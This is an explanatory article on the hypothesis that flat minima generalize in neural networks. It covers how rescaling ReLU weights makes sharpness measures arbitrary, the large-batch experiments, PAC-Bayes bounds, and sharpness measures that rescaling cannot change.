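# "Sharp minima can generalize": reparametrization and the flatness-generalization hypothesis

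## What a flat minimum is and why it was expected to generalize

The flatness hypothesis proposes that neural networks perform well on data they have never seen when training ends in a flat region of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights barely affect the errors, and poorly when it ends in a sharp, narrow one. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and experiments on large-batch training revived it in 2016. Soon afterwards, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that one can make a flat minimum sharp, by the usual measures, without changing what the network computes. Researchers have since debated how much of the hypothesis holds.

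### Weights, loss and batches

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier, for instance, combines pixels through several layers of weights and outputs a score for each label. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples. Every setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss gives each point a height, and these heights form the loss surface. A minimum is a point where no small step lowers the loss. Large networks usually have many minima that fit the training data about equally well.

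Users care about how a network performs on new data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines the generalization gap as the error rate on new data from the same source minus the error rate on the training set. A network that labels 99% of its training images correctly and 89% of new ones has a gap of ten percentage points. Two minima with the same training loss can have very different gaps, and flatness is one candidate for the property that distinguishes them.

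The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way downhill. An exact gradient needs a pass through the whole training set. SGD saves time by estimating it from a random handful of examples, the batch:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

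The learning rate sets the length of the step. Smaller batches give noisier estimates of the gradient, so the weights follow a less smooth path. Batch size also determines the number of steps in an epoch, which is one pass through the training set. With 50,000 training images, batches of 128 give about 390 steps per epoch and batches of 4,096 give about 12.

At a smooth minimum every slope is zero, so the shape of the loss surface there depends on second derivatives. The Hessian is the matrix of these second derivatives, with the entry in row i and column j taken with respect to weights i and j. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. If the curvature in one direction is λ, a small step of length t in that direction raises the loss by about ½λt². A step of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 if the curvature is 100, and by about 0.005 if it is 1.

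### Three measures of flatness

Dinh and colleagues wrote down three definitions of flatness that earlier papers had used, often loosely. In each, w is the minimum and L(w) is its training loss.

- **Volume.** Choose a small tolerance ε. Take the largest connected region around w in which the loss stays below L(w) + ε. The flatness of w is the volume of that region.
- **Curvature.** Take either the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at w, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, or the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Large values mean a sharp minimum.
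- **ε-sharpness.** Take a ball of radius ε around w and find the highest loss in it. The sharpness is (highest loss in the ball − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)).

The last two measures are closely related. For small ε, the ε-sharpness is approximately λε² / (2(1 + L(w))), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it depends on the curvature only in the steepest direction. Volume depends on all directions, and on the shape of the loss surface some distance from the minimum as well as at it.

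The measures can disagree even in two dimensions. Suppose two minima have zero loss, one with curvatures of 100 and 1 and the other with curvatures of 10 and 10. With a tolerance of 0.5, the low-loss region of the first is an ellipse with half-widths of 0.1 and 1, and that of the second is a circle with a radius of about 0.32. Both regions have an area of about 0.31, so the minima are equally flat by volume. The first is ten times as sharp by largest eigenvalue and about five times as sharp by trace (101 against 20). Their ε-sharpness within a radius of 0.1 is 0.5 and 0.05, respectively. The claim that flat minima generalize therefore depends on the measure of flatness, and evidence for one version need not support the others.

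### The description-length argument

The original reason to expect flat minima to generalize came from data compression. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs of a training set, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its remaining errors so that the receiver can reconstruct every output exactly. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one with the shortest total message. A network that memorizes noise in its data makes few errors but needs a long list of precise weights. Hinton and van Camp pointed out that transmitting every weight to the same precision wastes bits when some could be sent much less precisely without hurting the predictions.

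A year later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this into a claim about the loss surface in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and they expanded on it in 1997. Their first premise, which is nearly a definition, is that a flat minimum tolerates imprecise weights. They drew a box around the minimum, with one side per weight, within which all the weights can shift at once without pushing the error above a set limit. Each weight's tolerance is half the length of its side.

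The second premise is that imprecise weights take fewer bits to write down. If a weight between −1 and 1 must be correct to within 0.001, it has 1,000 distinguishable values, and naming one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If 0.01 is good enough, there are 100 values, and naming one takes about 6.6 bits. Each tenfold increase in tolerance saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per weight, which is 3.3 million bits for a million weights. The total for the network is B = Σ −log(tolerance), which their later paper *Nonlinear ICA through Low-Complexity Autoencoders* describes as the number of bits needed for all the weights "save a constant".

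In the example, that constant comes from the range of −1 to 1, which sender and receiver must agree on beforehand. Hinton and van Camp made the agreement explicit as a prior, a probability distribution over weights fixed in advance. If the prior is a bell curve of width s and the weight has a tolerance of width t, much smaller than s, then describing the weight takes log₂(s/t) bits plus terms that hardly depend on t. The number of bits needed for a given tolerance therefore depends on the prior. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber presented not having to choose a good prior explicitly as an advantage of their method. Dinh and colleagues see this as the source of the problem, because flatness depends on the coordinates used for the weights and the information-theoretic description length does not.

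The third premise is that a model with a shorter description fits fewer accidents of the training set, and so overfits less. This principle has a good record, but it is not a theorem about every task, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber needed two assumptions to support it. The first is that minima on the training set lie close to weights that would also be probable given the true relation between inputs and outputs. The second is that these probable weights do not form sharp peaks, so a model can capture the true relation well without specifying every weight precisely. The second assumption is close to assuming that good solutions are flat. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, uses the same reasoning to fit models that combine scientific equations with a neural network, and likewise grants that the benefit depends on further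 assumptions about the data and the model. Takeishi also recalls a condition that later discussions often omit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber held that flatness alone does not guarantee a short description, and that the minimum should be equally flat for each weight.

Their algorithm, flat minimum search, ran gradient descent on the training error plus λB to find both a low error and a large box. Here λ is a positive number that the algorithm adjusts during training. The penalty involves second derivatives, but an efficient way of calculating them kept the computation per step at the same order as in ordinary training. In practice the method widened the tolerance of weights that contributed little to the output, until whole units dropped out of the network.

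Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested flat minimum search on three kinds of task. The first was a classification problem with deliberately noisy data, on which no method can achieve an error rate below 9.27%. Over ten pairs of networks with 200 training points, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, while flat minimum search ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it and left a single hidden unit in use. In the second test, 20 recurrent networks (networks that carry a memory from one time step to the next) all solved a small memory task and switched off the one unnecessary hidden unit. The third task was to predict the German stock index DAX from training sets of 24, 228 and 320 examples, and they report results up to 63% better than the best competing method. These results are good, but the problems are tiny, and because the method pruned the networks while searching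 for flat minima, the results support the search for simple networks at least as much as they support flatness itself.

### Large batches and sharp minima

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) made flatness a central topic in deep learning. Large batches let many processors share the work of each training step, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way did worse on test data. To study this, Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on image and speech data with batches of 256 examples and with batches holding 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for the CIFAR datasets. They used Adam, a common variant of SGD, ran each configuration five times from different random starts, and trained until the loss stopped improving.

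Their sharpness measure was a version of ε-sharpness that used a box instead of a ball. Each weight w could move by at most ε(|w| + 1), and they multiplied the result by 100. Finding the true maximum in the box takes too much computation, so they approximated it with ten steps of an optimizer. The table gives averages for three of the networks, with ε = 0.001.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
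|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

A value of 925 means that moving each weight by roughly a thousandth can raise a loss near zero to about 9, compared with 2.3 for guessing uniformly among ten labels. The large-batch networks fit the training data almost exactly as well as the small-batch ones, and the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.99% training accuracy in both regimes. Test accuracy did not peak and then decline, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Keskar and colleagues also found that the loss around the large-batch minima rose sharply within a small subspace, for example 5% of the whole space, and stayed relatively flat in most other directions.

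Within each network, the sharper minimum was less accurate, but a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy across networks. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose 33-fold and accuracy fell by more than 5 points.

Keskar and colleagues explained the pattern by gradient noise. A sharp minimum sits in a narrow basin, and the noise in small-batch steps pushes the weights out of it. They keep moving until they reach a basin wide enough to hold them despite the noise. Large batches produce too little noise for this, so training settles in whatever basin lies near the start. Consistent with this, the small-batch solutions ended 3 to 10 times as far from the initial weights as the large-batch solutions. In a warm-start test, Keskar and colleagues trained a network with small batches for 100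 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and started a large-batch run from each saved point. Runs from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima with poor accuracy, while runs from later epochs ended in flatter minima with better accuracy, which also fits the explanation. By the later epochs, though, the small-batch phase had already found good weights, so the test shows that large batches can keep a good solution but not that flatness made it good.

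Another of their experiments fits the hypothesis less well. They enlarged the image training sets with shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the pictures. With this augmentation, the large-batch version of the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% accuracy, against 89.82% for the small-batch version, and the large-batch CIFAR-100 network reached 65.88% against 63.05%. The large-batch networks no longer had an accuracy deficit, but their sharpness was still 469 and 271, respectively.

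Recent theory has also complicated the noise account by showing that noise can drive the weights out of flat regions as well as into them. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves exactly a model with purely linear layers and noisy training labels. In this model, SGD tends towards minima where the gradient varies little from batch to batch. These are the flattest minima only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. When it is uneven, SGD moves towards sharper minima, which can become arbitrarily sharp as the imbalance grows. Xu and colleagues saw the same tendency in small nonlinear networks, including transformers.

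### Longer training, and what a correlation can show

*Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) was an early reply. It argued that large-batch runs generalize worse because they make far fewer updates in the same number of epochs. Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that test accuracy can still benefit from a long phase at a high learning rate during which the validation error (the error on held-out data) hardly changes.

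On CIFAR-10, a 44-layer residual network reached 92.83% validation accuracy with batches of 128 and 86.10% with batches of 4,096. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which restores the amount of noise per step, increased the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%. Normalizing the network's internal signals over small sub-batches, as a small-batch run does anyway, increased it to 90.50%. Also training longer, so that both regimes made the same number of updates, increased it to 93.07%. Together, the three changes eliminated the large-batch deficit or reduced it to within 0.2 points on all six MNIST and CIFAR networks tested.

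This rules out batch size as the root cause, but it does not refute the flatness hypothesis, and Hoffer and colleagues assumed that flat minima matter. They observed that the distance of the weights from their starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, as in a random walk over rough terrain. To reach a basin of width d, the weights must travel at least a distance d. That takes a number of steps exponential in d, so a run with few updates never gets that far. They compared accuracies, so their results don't show whether the repaired large-batch networks ended in flat minima.

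The larger problem is experimental design. Keskar and colleagues varied batch size and saw sharpness and test accuracy change together. Jiang and colleagues describe two causal explanations that fit the same data, and an experiment that varies only one setting cannot distinguish between them. Batch size may change sharpness, which in turn changes generalization, or it may change both separately, in which case flattening the minimum by other means would not improve generalization. The number of updates is a plausible common cause of both, and with the enlarged training sets, accuracy recovered while the minima stayed sharp.

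Varying a different setting can reverse the correlation. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, estimated the volume of the low-loss region that straight lines from each minimum can reach. When they varied batch size, they found the familiar pattern of small batches giving larger volumes and better accuracy. Then they varied the amount of training data and compared the resulting networks on the loss surface of the smallest data set. On MNIST, the network trained on all 60,000 digits reached 97.7% test accuracy but had a smaller volume than the network trained on 60 digits, which reached 67.5%. Learning rate raises a similar problem. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports that sharpness correlates with learning rate even where this does not help predict generalization.

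## How rescaling makes a flat minimum sharp

Dinh and colleagues raised a mathematical objection, so better experiments could not answer it, though they might settle how batch size or learning rate affects a network. The usual measures of sharpness depend on both the function and how the weights express it. One can make a trained network far sharper without changing any of its outputs.

### One function at many points in weight space

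The argument relies on the rectifier, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which many networks apply between layers. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying z by a positive number α does not change its sign, so ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). Multiplying one layer's weights by α therefore multiplies that layer's output by α, and dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels the change. This operation is called rescaling. The network's output stays the same for every input, so its accuracy on new data does too. If the layers have biases, which are constants added to their sums, rescaling also multiplies the biases of the first of the two layers by α.

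The smallest network that shows the effect has two weights, a and b, and outputs b·ReLU(a·x). Suppose the training set is a single example with input x = 1 and correct output y = 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive a, the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the minima form a curve through points such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). All of these minima give the same function. The Hessian of the loss at a minimum (a, b) is [[b², 1], [1, a²]].

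| Weights (a, b) | Hessian | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 and 0 |
| (10, 0.1) | [[0.01, 1], [1, 100]] | 100.01 and 0 |

The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change. Across the curve, the second point is about fifty times as sharp. Adding 0.1 to b at (1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 1.1 and raises the loss to 0.005. The same step at (10, 0.1) changes the output from 1 to 2 and raises the loss to 0.5.

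### What rescaling does to each measure

Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens in rectifier networks generally, and they took the common measures of flatness one by one.

Volume cannot rank minima by flatness because it is infinite at every minimum. In the example, with a tolerance of 0.005, the low-loss region contains every point where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a strip that gets thinner as a grows but never ends. Its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, and each further tenfold increase in a adds the same area. The general proof, for a network with one hidden layer and nonzero weights in both layers, starts with a small box of low-loss weights around the minimum and rescales the whole box. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, the volume of the box changes by a factor of α^(n₁ − n₂), which can be arbitrarily large when n₁ and n₂ differ. When they are equal,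 the box keeps its volume, but a large enough α moves it to where it no longer overlaps its old position. Repeating the step produces infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume inside one connected low-loss region, so the volume of that region is infinite.

Fan and colleagues' straight-line estimate of volume can be finite. Rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines, so it changes this volume by the same factor of α^(n₁ − n₂). That factor is 1 in the two-weight network but can be extremely large when one layer has thousands more weights than the other. To compensate, Fan and colleagues scale their random directions to the size of the weights in each part of the network.

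Differentiating the loss twice shows that rescaling can make the curvature arbitrarily large at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian. The loss at (θ₁, θ₂) equals the loss at (αθ₁, θ₂/α), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two layers. Rescaling therefore divides the Hessian entries for pairs of first-layer weights by α², multiplies those for pairs of second-layer weights by α², and leaves the mixed entries unchanged, as in the table. At a minimum with a nonzero Hessian, some diagonal entry is positive. That entry can be made arbitrarily large with a small enough α if it belongs to the first layer, or a large enough α if it belongs to the second. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it grows without limit, and so does the trace.

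Rescaling a deeper network can sharpen many directions at once, so requiring only that most directions be flat does little to save the hypothesis. With K layers, one can multiply the smallest layer by β^(K−1) and divide each of the others by β, which leaves the function unchanged and raises the curvature in all the other layers by β². If the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, a large enough β pushes at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen value. For a Hessian with 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues and a smallest layer of 100 weights, that is at least 900. Dinh and colleagues add that biases can reduce this number.

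For ε-sharpness, which is based on the highest loss within a distance ε of the minimum, Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its weight vector has length ε. The ball of radius ε around the new point then includes a point where the first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The highest loss in the ball is therefore at least that of the best constant function. In the example with ε = 0.1, the ball around the rescaled point (0.1, 10) includes (0, 10), where the loss is 0.5, whereas the highest loss within 0.1 of (1, 1) is only about 0.011. The argument also applies to the box that Keskar and colleagues used, because it extends at least ε from the minimum along every coordinate.

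A second version of Keskar and colleagues' measure searches only a randomly chosen subspace of the weights. Dinh and colleagues report finding no comparable construction for this version in ordinary rectifier networks. Their proof for the full-space version relies on a particular point where a whole layer is zero, and a random subspace usually doesn't contain that point. The Hessian formula suggests that rescaling would raise the random-subspace measure too, because a random direction almost always has some component in the layer whose curvature grows, but this does not prove that the measure rises for a given ε.

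Rescaling changes slopes away from a minimum just as easily. Dinh and colleagues prove that the slope of such a network's loss has no upper limit unless the loss is constant. Another family of generalization proofs relies on there being a limit.

### Changing the coordinates

Rescaling moves the weights to another point in the same space. Dinh and colleagues also make a broader argument, in which only the coordinates that describe the network change. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) distinguish the two cases in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. Rescaling is a symmetry of one loss function on one space, while a change of coordinates links two spaces, each with its own loss function.

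Take a model with one weight θ and a loss of ½(θ − 1)², which has a curvature of 1. Now describe the same model by a new weight η, with θ = 10η. The loss becomes ½(10η − 1)², and its curvature is 100. With θ = η/10 instead, the curvature would be 0.01. For many weights, the rule at a minimum is

new Hessian = Jᵀ × old Hessian × J

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the old coordinates with respect to the new ones. The stretching need not be uniform. Dinh and colleagues construct a change of coordinates that acts only inside a ball around a chosen minimum, so it can make that minimum sharper or flatter and leave the others alone. With enough such changes, one can put any finite set of minima in any order of sharpness.

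Engineers change coordinates in practice too. Weight normalization, a method for speeding up training, represents a weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖, so s sets its length and v sets its direction, and the length of v has no effect on the network. A step of 0.1 perpendicular to v turns it by about 5.7 degrees if v has length 1, but by only about 0.6 degrees if v has length 10, so lengthening v tenfold divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Rescaling v can therefore make any minimum as flat or as sharp as one likes with respect to v, though the curvature with respect to s doesn't change. In these coordinates, even the random-subspace measure can be made arbitrarily low.

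Kristiadi and colleagues show how to measure curvature in a way that doesn't depend on the coordinates. Their method uses a metric, which is a rule for measuring the length of a small step. If one divides the Hessian by the metric (strictly, multiplies it by the metric's inverse) and converts both when the coordinates change, the eigenvalues of the result stay the same. In the one-weight example, a step of 1 in η is a step of 10 in θ, so the squared length and the curvature both grow by a factor of 100, and their ratio remains 1. Rescaling the weights still changes the eigenvalues, a problem Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. With the ordinary metric, the largest eigenvalue is still 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The result also depends on which metric one chooses. A person who started from η and gave its steps their ordinary length would get 100 instead of 1.

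### Which claims the theorems refute

Rescaling refutes the claim that sharp minima generalize badly. Any network that generalizes well has an equivalent that generalizes exactly as well and has curvature as high as one likes. Raw sharpness also can't reliably rank minima by how well they generalize, because given a good minimum and a bad one, both with nonzero Hessians, one can rescale the good one until it is sharper.

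Rescaling can make a flat minimum as sharp as one likes, but it can flatten a minimum only so far, so the claim that flat minima generalize well survives. In the example, the trace is a² + b² with ab = 1, which has no upper limit but never falls below 2. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, derive this floor for deeper networks without biases. If T₁, …, T_D are the contributions of the D layers to the trace, the lowest trace that rescaling can reach is D × (T₁ × … × T_D)^(1/D). At (10, 0.1) this gives 2 × √(0.01 × 100) = 2, the value at (1, 1). A function that generalizes badly and has a high floor has no flat version under rescaling, so it is not a counterexample. Free changes of coordinates have no such floor and can flatten a bad minimum too. They disprove any theorem that flat minima generalize in every coordinate system, but they don't affect an empirical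 hypothesis about the weights that engineers actually train, because nobody uses those coordinates in practice.

Counterexamples to the remaining claim must come from experiments, such as the flat but poorly generalizing minima that Fan and colleagues found with very small training sets. Their other results are more favorable to the hypothesis. When they added wrongly labelled images to the training set, the networks still fitted the original images but generalized worse, and their low-loss volumes were typically smaller, even when the added images amounted to only about 3% of the original set. They conclude that, for a given training set, flat minima generalize better than most sharp ones, although a few sharp minima that training rarely finds generalize even better.

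The theorems also don't establish where training ends up. A network at (10, 0.1) exists, but ordinary training is unlikely to reach it from a small, balanced start. Gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps a² − b² constant. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) proves this for each hidden unit of a network with one hidden layer. At (10, 0.1) the difference is 99.99, so gradient flow can reach that point only from a start where a is already about 10 or more. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) points out, for a single hidden unit, that the layers stay balanced from a start near zero. With steps of realistic size, the balance still roughly holds. In an experiment in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018), three layers with small, balanced starting weights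 had squared norms (sums of squared weights) of 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68 after 10,000 steps.

Gradient descent is unstable at a minimum whose largest eigenvalue exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. Near (10, 0.1), each step at that rate multiplies a small error in the sharp direction by 1 − 0.1 × 100.01, or about −9, so the weights move away from the minimum. Near (1, 1), the factor is 0.8, so they converge. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the largest eigenvalue often rises during training until it reaches this limit and then levels off, and *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the levelling-off mathematically. Raw sharpness therefore affects training even though it does not determine what the finished network computes. Flatness and generalization could be correlated among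 trained networks as a result, but this does not show that they are, or that one causes the other.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and the role of the prior

A more constructive reply asks what has to accompany flatness to guarantee generalization. PAC-Bayes theory gives one answer. It starts with a prior P over the weights, fixed before anyone sees the training data. After training, one chooses another distribution Q, usually the trained weights plus random noise, and measures how far it is from the prior with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

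KL(Q‖P) = average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q

Here q and p are the probability densities of Q and P. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when Q favours weights that P treats as improbable. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, write the resulting guarantee in a form that contains sharpness explicitly. With m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

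average loss on new data ≤ training loss + expected sharpness + 4√[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / m]

The left side of the bound is the average for the noisy networks drawn from Q. Expected sharpness is the average rise in training loss from adding the noise to the trained weights. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ for every weight, and the noise has the same σ. The KL divergence is then the squared norm of the weights divided by 2σ². For small noise, the expected sharpness is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. A smaller σ reduces the sharpness term but increases the KL term, so the bound depends on both the sharpness and the size of the weights.

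In the two-weight network with σ = 0.1, both terms grow about fiftyfold under the rescaling.

| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Squared norm of the weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Expected sharpness (approximate) | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 100 | 5,000.5 |

The theorem requires a bounded loss and is useful only with many examples, so these numbers only illustrate how the terms change. Choosing a different σ would not remove the rescaled point's disadvantage, because the product of the last two rows does not depend on σ. That product is 1 at (1, 1) and about 2,500 at (10, 0.1). But a loose upper bound is not evidence of a large generalization gap. The bound holds for every Q at once, so anyone given the network at (10, 0.1) can rescale it to (1, 1), where it computes the same function, and use the tighter bound there.

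Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, turn this into a general method. They use the same two-weight network to show that rescaling can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large. They then prove that the bound remains valid with the smallest divergence over all rescalings of Q and P. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half. Some bounds fell from above 100% error, where they are useless, to below it.

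Sharpness and norm rise together here, but not always. The rescaling that minimizes the norm can differ from the one that minimizes the trace, and between those two rescalings, lowering either quantity raises the other. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) notes that this makes the combination of sharpness and norm harder to manipulate than sharpness alone.

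Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether the combination also tracks generalization. They trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but those trained with more random labels made more errors on new images. Sharpness alone predicted these errors poorly. At a fixed expected sharpness, the networks that generalized worse had larger norms, which is consistent with the bound. On MNIST, test error kept falling as they widened a network, but the combined measure stopped improving at 128 hidden units, so it explains only some of the pattern.

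Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, answer Dinh and colleagues more directly. They judge a model by its Bayesian evidence, the probability it assigns to the training labels, averaged over all weights under the prior. Near a minimum, the evidence depends on the ratio of each curvature to the prior's precision, the inverse of its variance. Under θ = 10η, the curvature rises a hundredfold. The prior becomes ten times as narrow in the new coordinate, so its precision also rises a hundredfold and the ratio stays the same. Smith and Le argue that rescaling the weights without rescaling the prior changes the model. They concede that the usual approximation to the evidence, which treats the loss as quadratic around the minimum, can still depend on the coordinates.

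The KL divergence also doesn't change if P and Q are both converted to new coordinates. It changes in the two-weight example because Q moves while P stays centred at zero with equal widths for a and b. A prior ten times as wide for a and a tenth as wide for b, with the noise scaled to match, would give (10, 0.1) the same figures that (1, 1) has in the table. The prior therefore determines which weights count as large and which perturbations count as small, and sharpness has no fixed meaning without one. The PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior chosen before the data arrive, but it is informative only if the prior gives reasonable probability to the weights that training finds.

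## Sharpness measures that rescaling cannot change, and how well they predict

Sharpness depends on which perturbations count as small, so one remedy is to scale the perturbation of each weight by the weight's size. Kwon and colleagues did this in 2021 with adaptive sharpness, which lets a weight of 10 move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. Several other measures are also unchanged by rescaling. Each of them is invariant to only some of the reparametrizations that preserve a network's function, and they have predicted generalization with mixed success.

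### Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness

Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in training loss over all perturbations δ that satisfy

√[Σ (δᵢ/wᵢ)²] ≤ ρ

where wᵢ is a weight, δᵢ is the change to it, and ρ is a small number. Some versions limit the largest ratio instead of the sum. Rescaling multiplies each weight and its permitted change by the same factor, so the same functions lie within reach before and after. In the two-weight network, raising a by 10% changes the output from 1 to 1.1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

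For small ρ, the adaptive sharpness of a minimum is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of a weighted Hessian, whose entry in row i and column j is Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|. At (1, 1) the weighting leaves the Hessian unchanged, and the largest eigenvalue is 2. At (10, 0.1) the Hessian entries 0.01, 1 and 100 become 0.01 × 10 × 10, 1 × 10 × 0.1 and 100 × 0.1 × 0.1. These all equal 1, so the largest eigenvalue is again 2.

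The same argument covers every case in which multiplying individual weights leaves the function unchanged. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* lists several in current architectures, including the query and key matrices of a transformer, which together set how strongly one part of the input influences another. The function depends only on the product of these two matrices, so rotating both together also leaves it unchanged. But a rotation mixes weights of different sizes, so it generally changes adaptive sharpness.

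Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness, also in 2021. It usually applies to one layer, the last. In the form that Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, use, it is

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ × trace(Hₛₜ)

The sum runs over all pairs of rows s and t of the layer's weight matrix. ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the inner product of the two rows, and Hₛₜ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those two rows. Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum. For the weight b in the two-weight network, κ = b² × a², which is 1 at every minimum.

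Rescaling a whole layer leaves κ unchanged, but rescaling its input units by different factors changes it. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives κ = ‖h‖² × trace(WᵀPW) for a classifier and a single example, where h is the vector of signals entering the last layer, W is that layer's weight matrix, and P depends only on the predicted probabilities. Suppose h has only two entries, which are equal and contribute equally to the trace. Multiplying one entry by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 preserves the function but raises κ about 25-fold.

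κ also falls as a classifier becomes more confident, because P shrinks towards zero. If one scales up the last layer of a two-class network until the probability of the correct label rises from 0.9 to 0.999, κ falls about ninefold, although every predicted label stays the same. Adaptive sharpness has the same weakness with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. One correction is to divide the network's output scores by their spread before measuring sharpness.

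### Merging equivalent weights and choosing a metric

A more radical approach treats all equivalent weight settings as one point. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the resulting space. In the two-weight network, all settings with the same product merge, leaving one coordinate, β = ab. The loss is ½(β − 1)², which has a curvature of 1.

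Stretching this coordinate would still change the curvature, so even after merging one needs a metric like the one Kristiadi and colleagues use. Miyagawa takes the metric as given. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) derives one for networks with one hidden layer, based on how far a step in the parameters moves the outputs on the training inputs.

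Miyagawa also explains why this kind of flatness might matter. A network's first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix, so a small change to that matrix affects later layers much as a small change to the input would. A network that tolerates the first must therefore tolerate the second. For a network with one output that fits its training data perfectly under squared error, this gives

average squared slope of the output with respect to the input ≤ (Λ²C²/r²) × quotient flatness

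The average runs over the training inputs. Λ is the largest factor by which the first layer stretches any input, r is the length of the shortest training input, and C relates the chosen metric to ordinary distance in the first layer.

Low sensitivity to inputs limits the error on new data only if nearly all new inputs lie close to training inputs, the true function varies slowly, and the network is linear around each training input. Miyagawa grants that the first assumption is restrictive for diffuse, high-dimensional data. In the experiment, the training set had 25 points in four dimensions, and every test input lay within 0.15 of one of them. All 28 networks that fitted the data satisfied the bound. This confirms the theorem in a setting designed to meet its assumptions, but it provides little evidence about image classifiers.

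The Fisher information matrix provides a metric that measures a step in weight space by how much it changes the network's predicted probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as trace(G⁻¹H), where G is this matrix and H is the Hessian. Predictions don't depend on the coordinates, so where G has an inverse, this trace is the same in all smooth coordinate systems, and rescaling does not change it.

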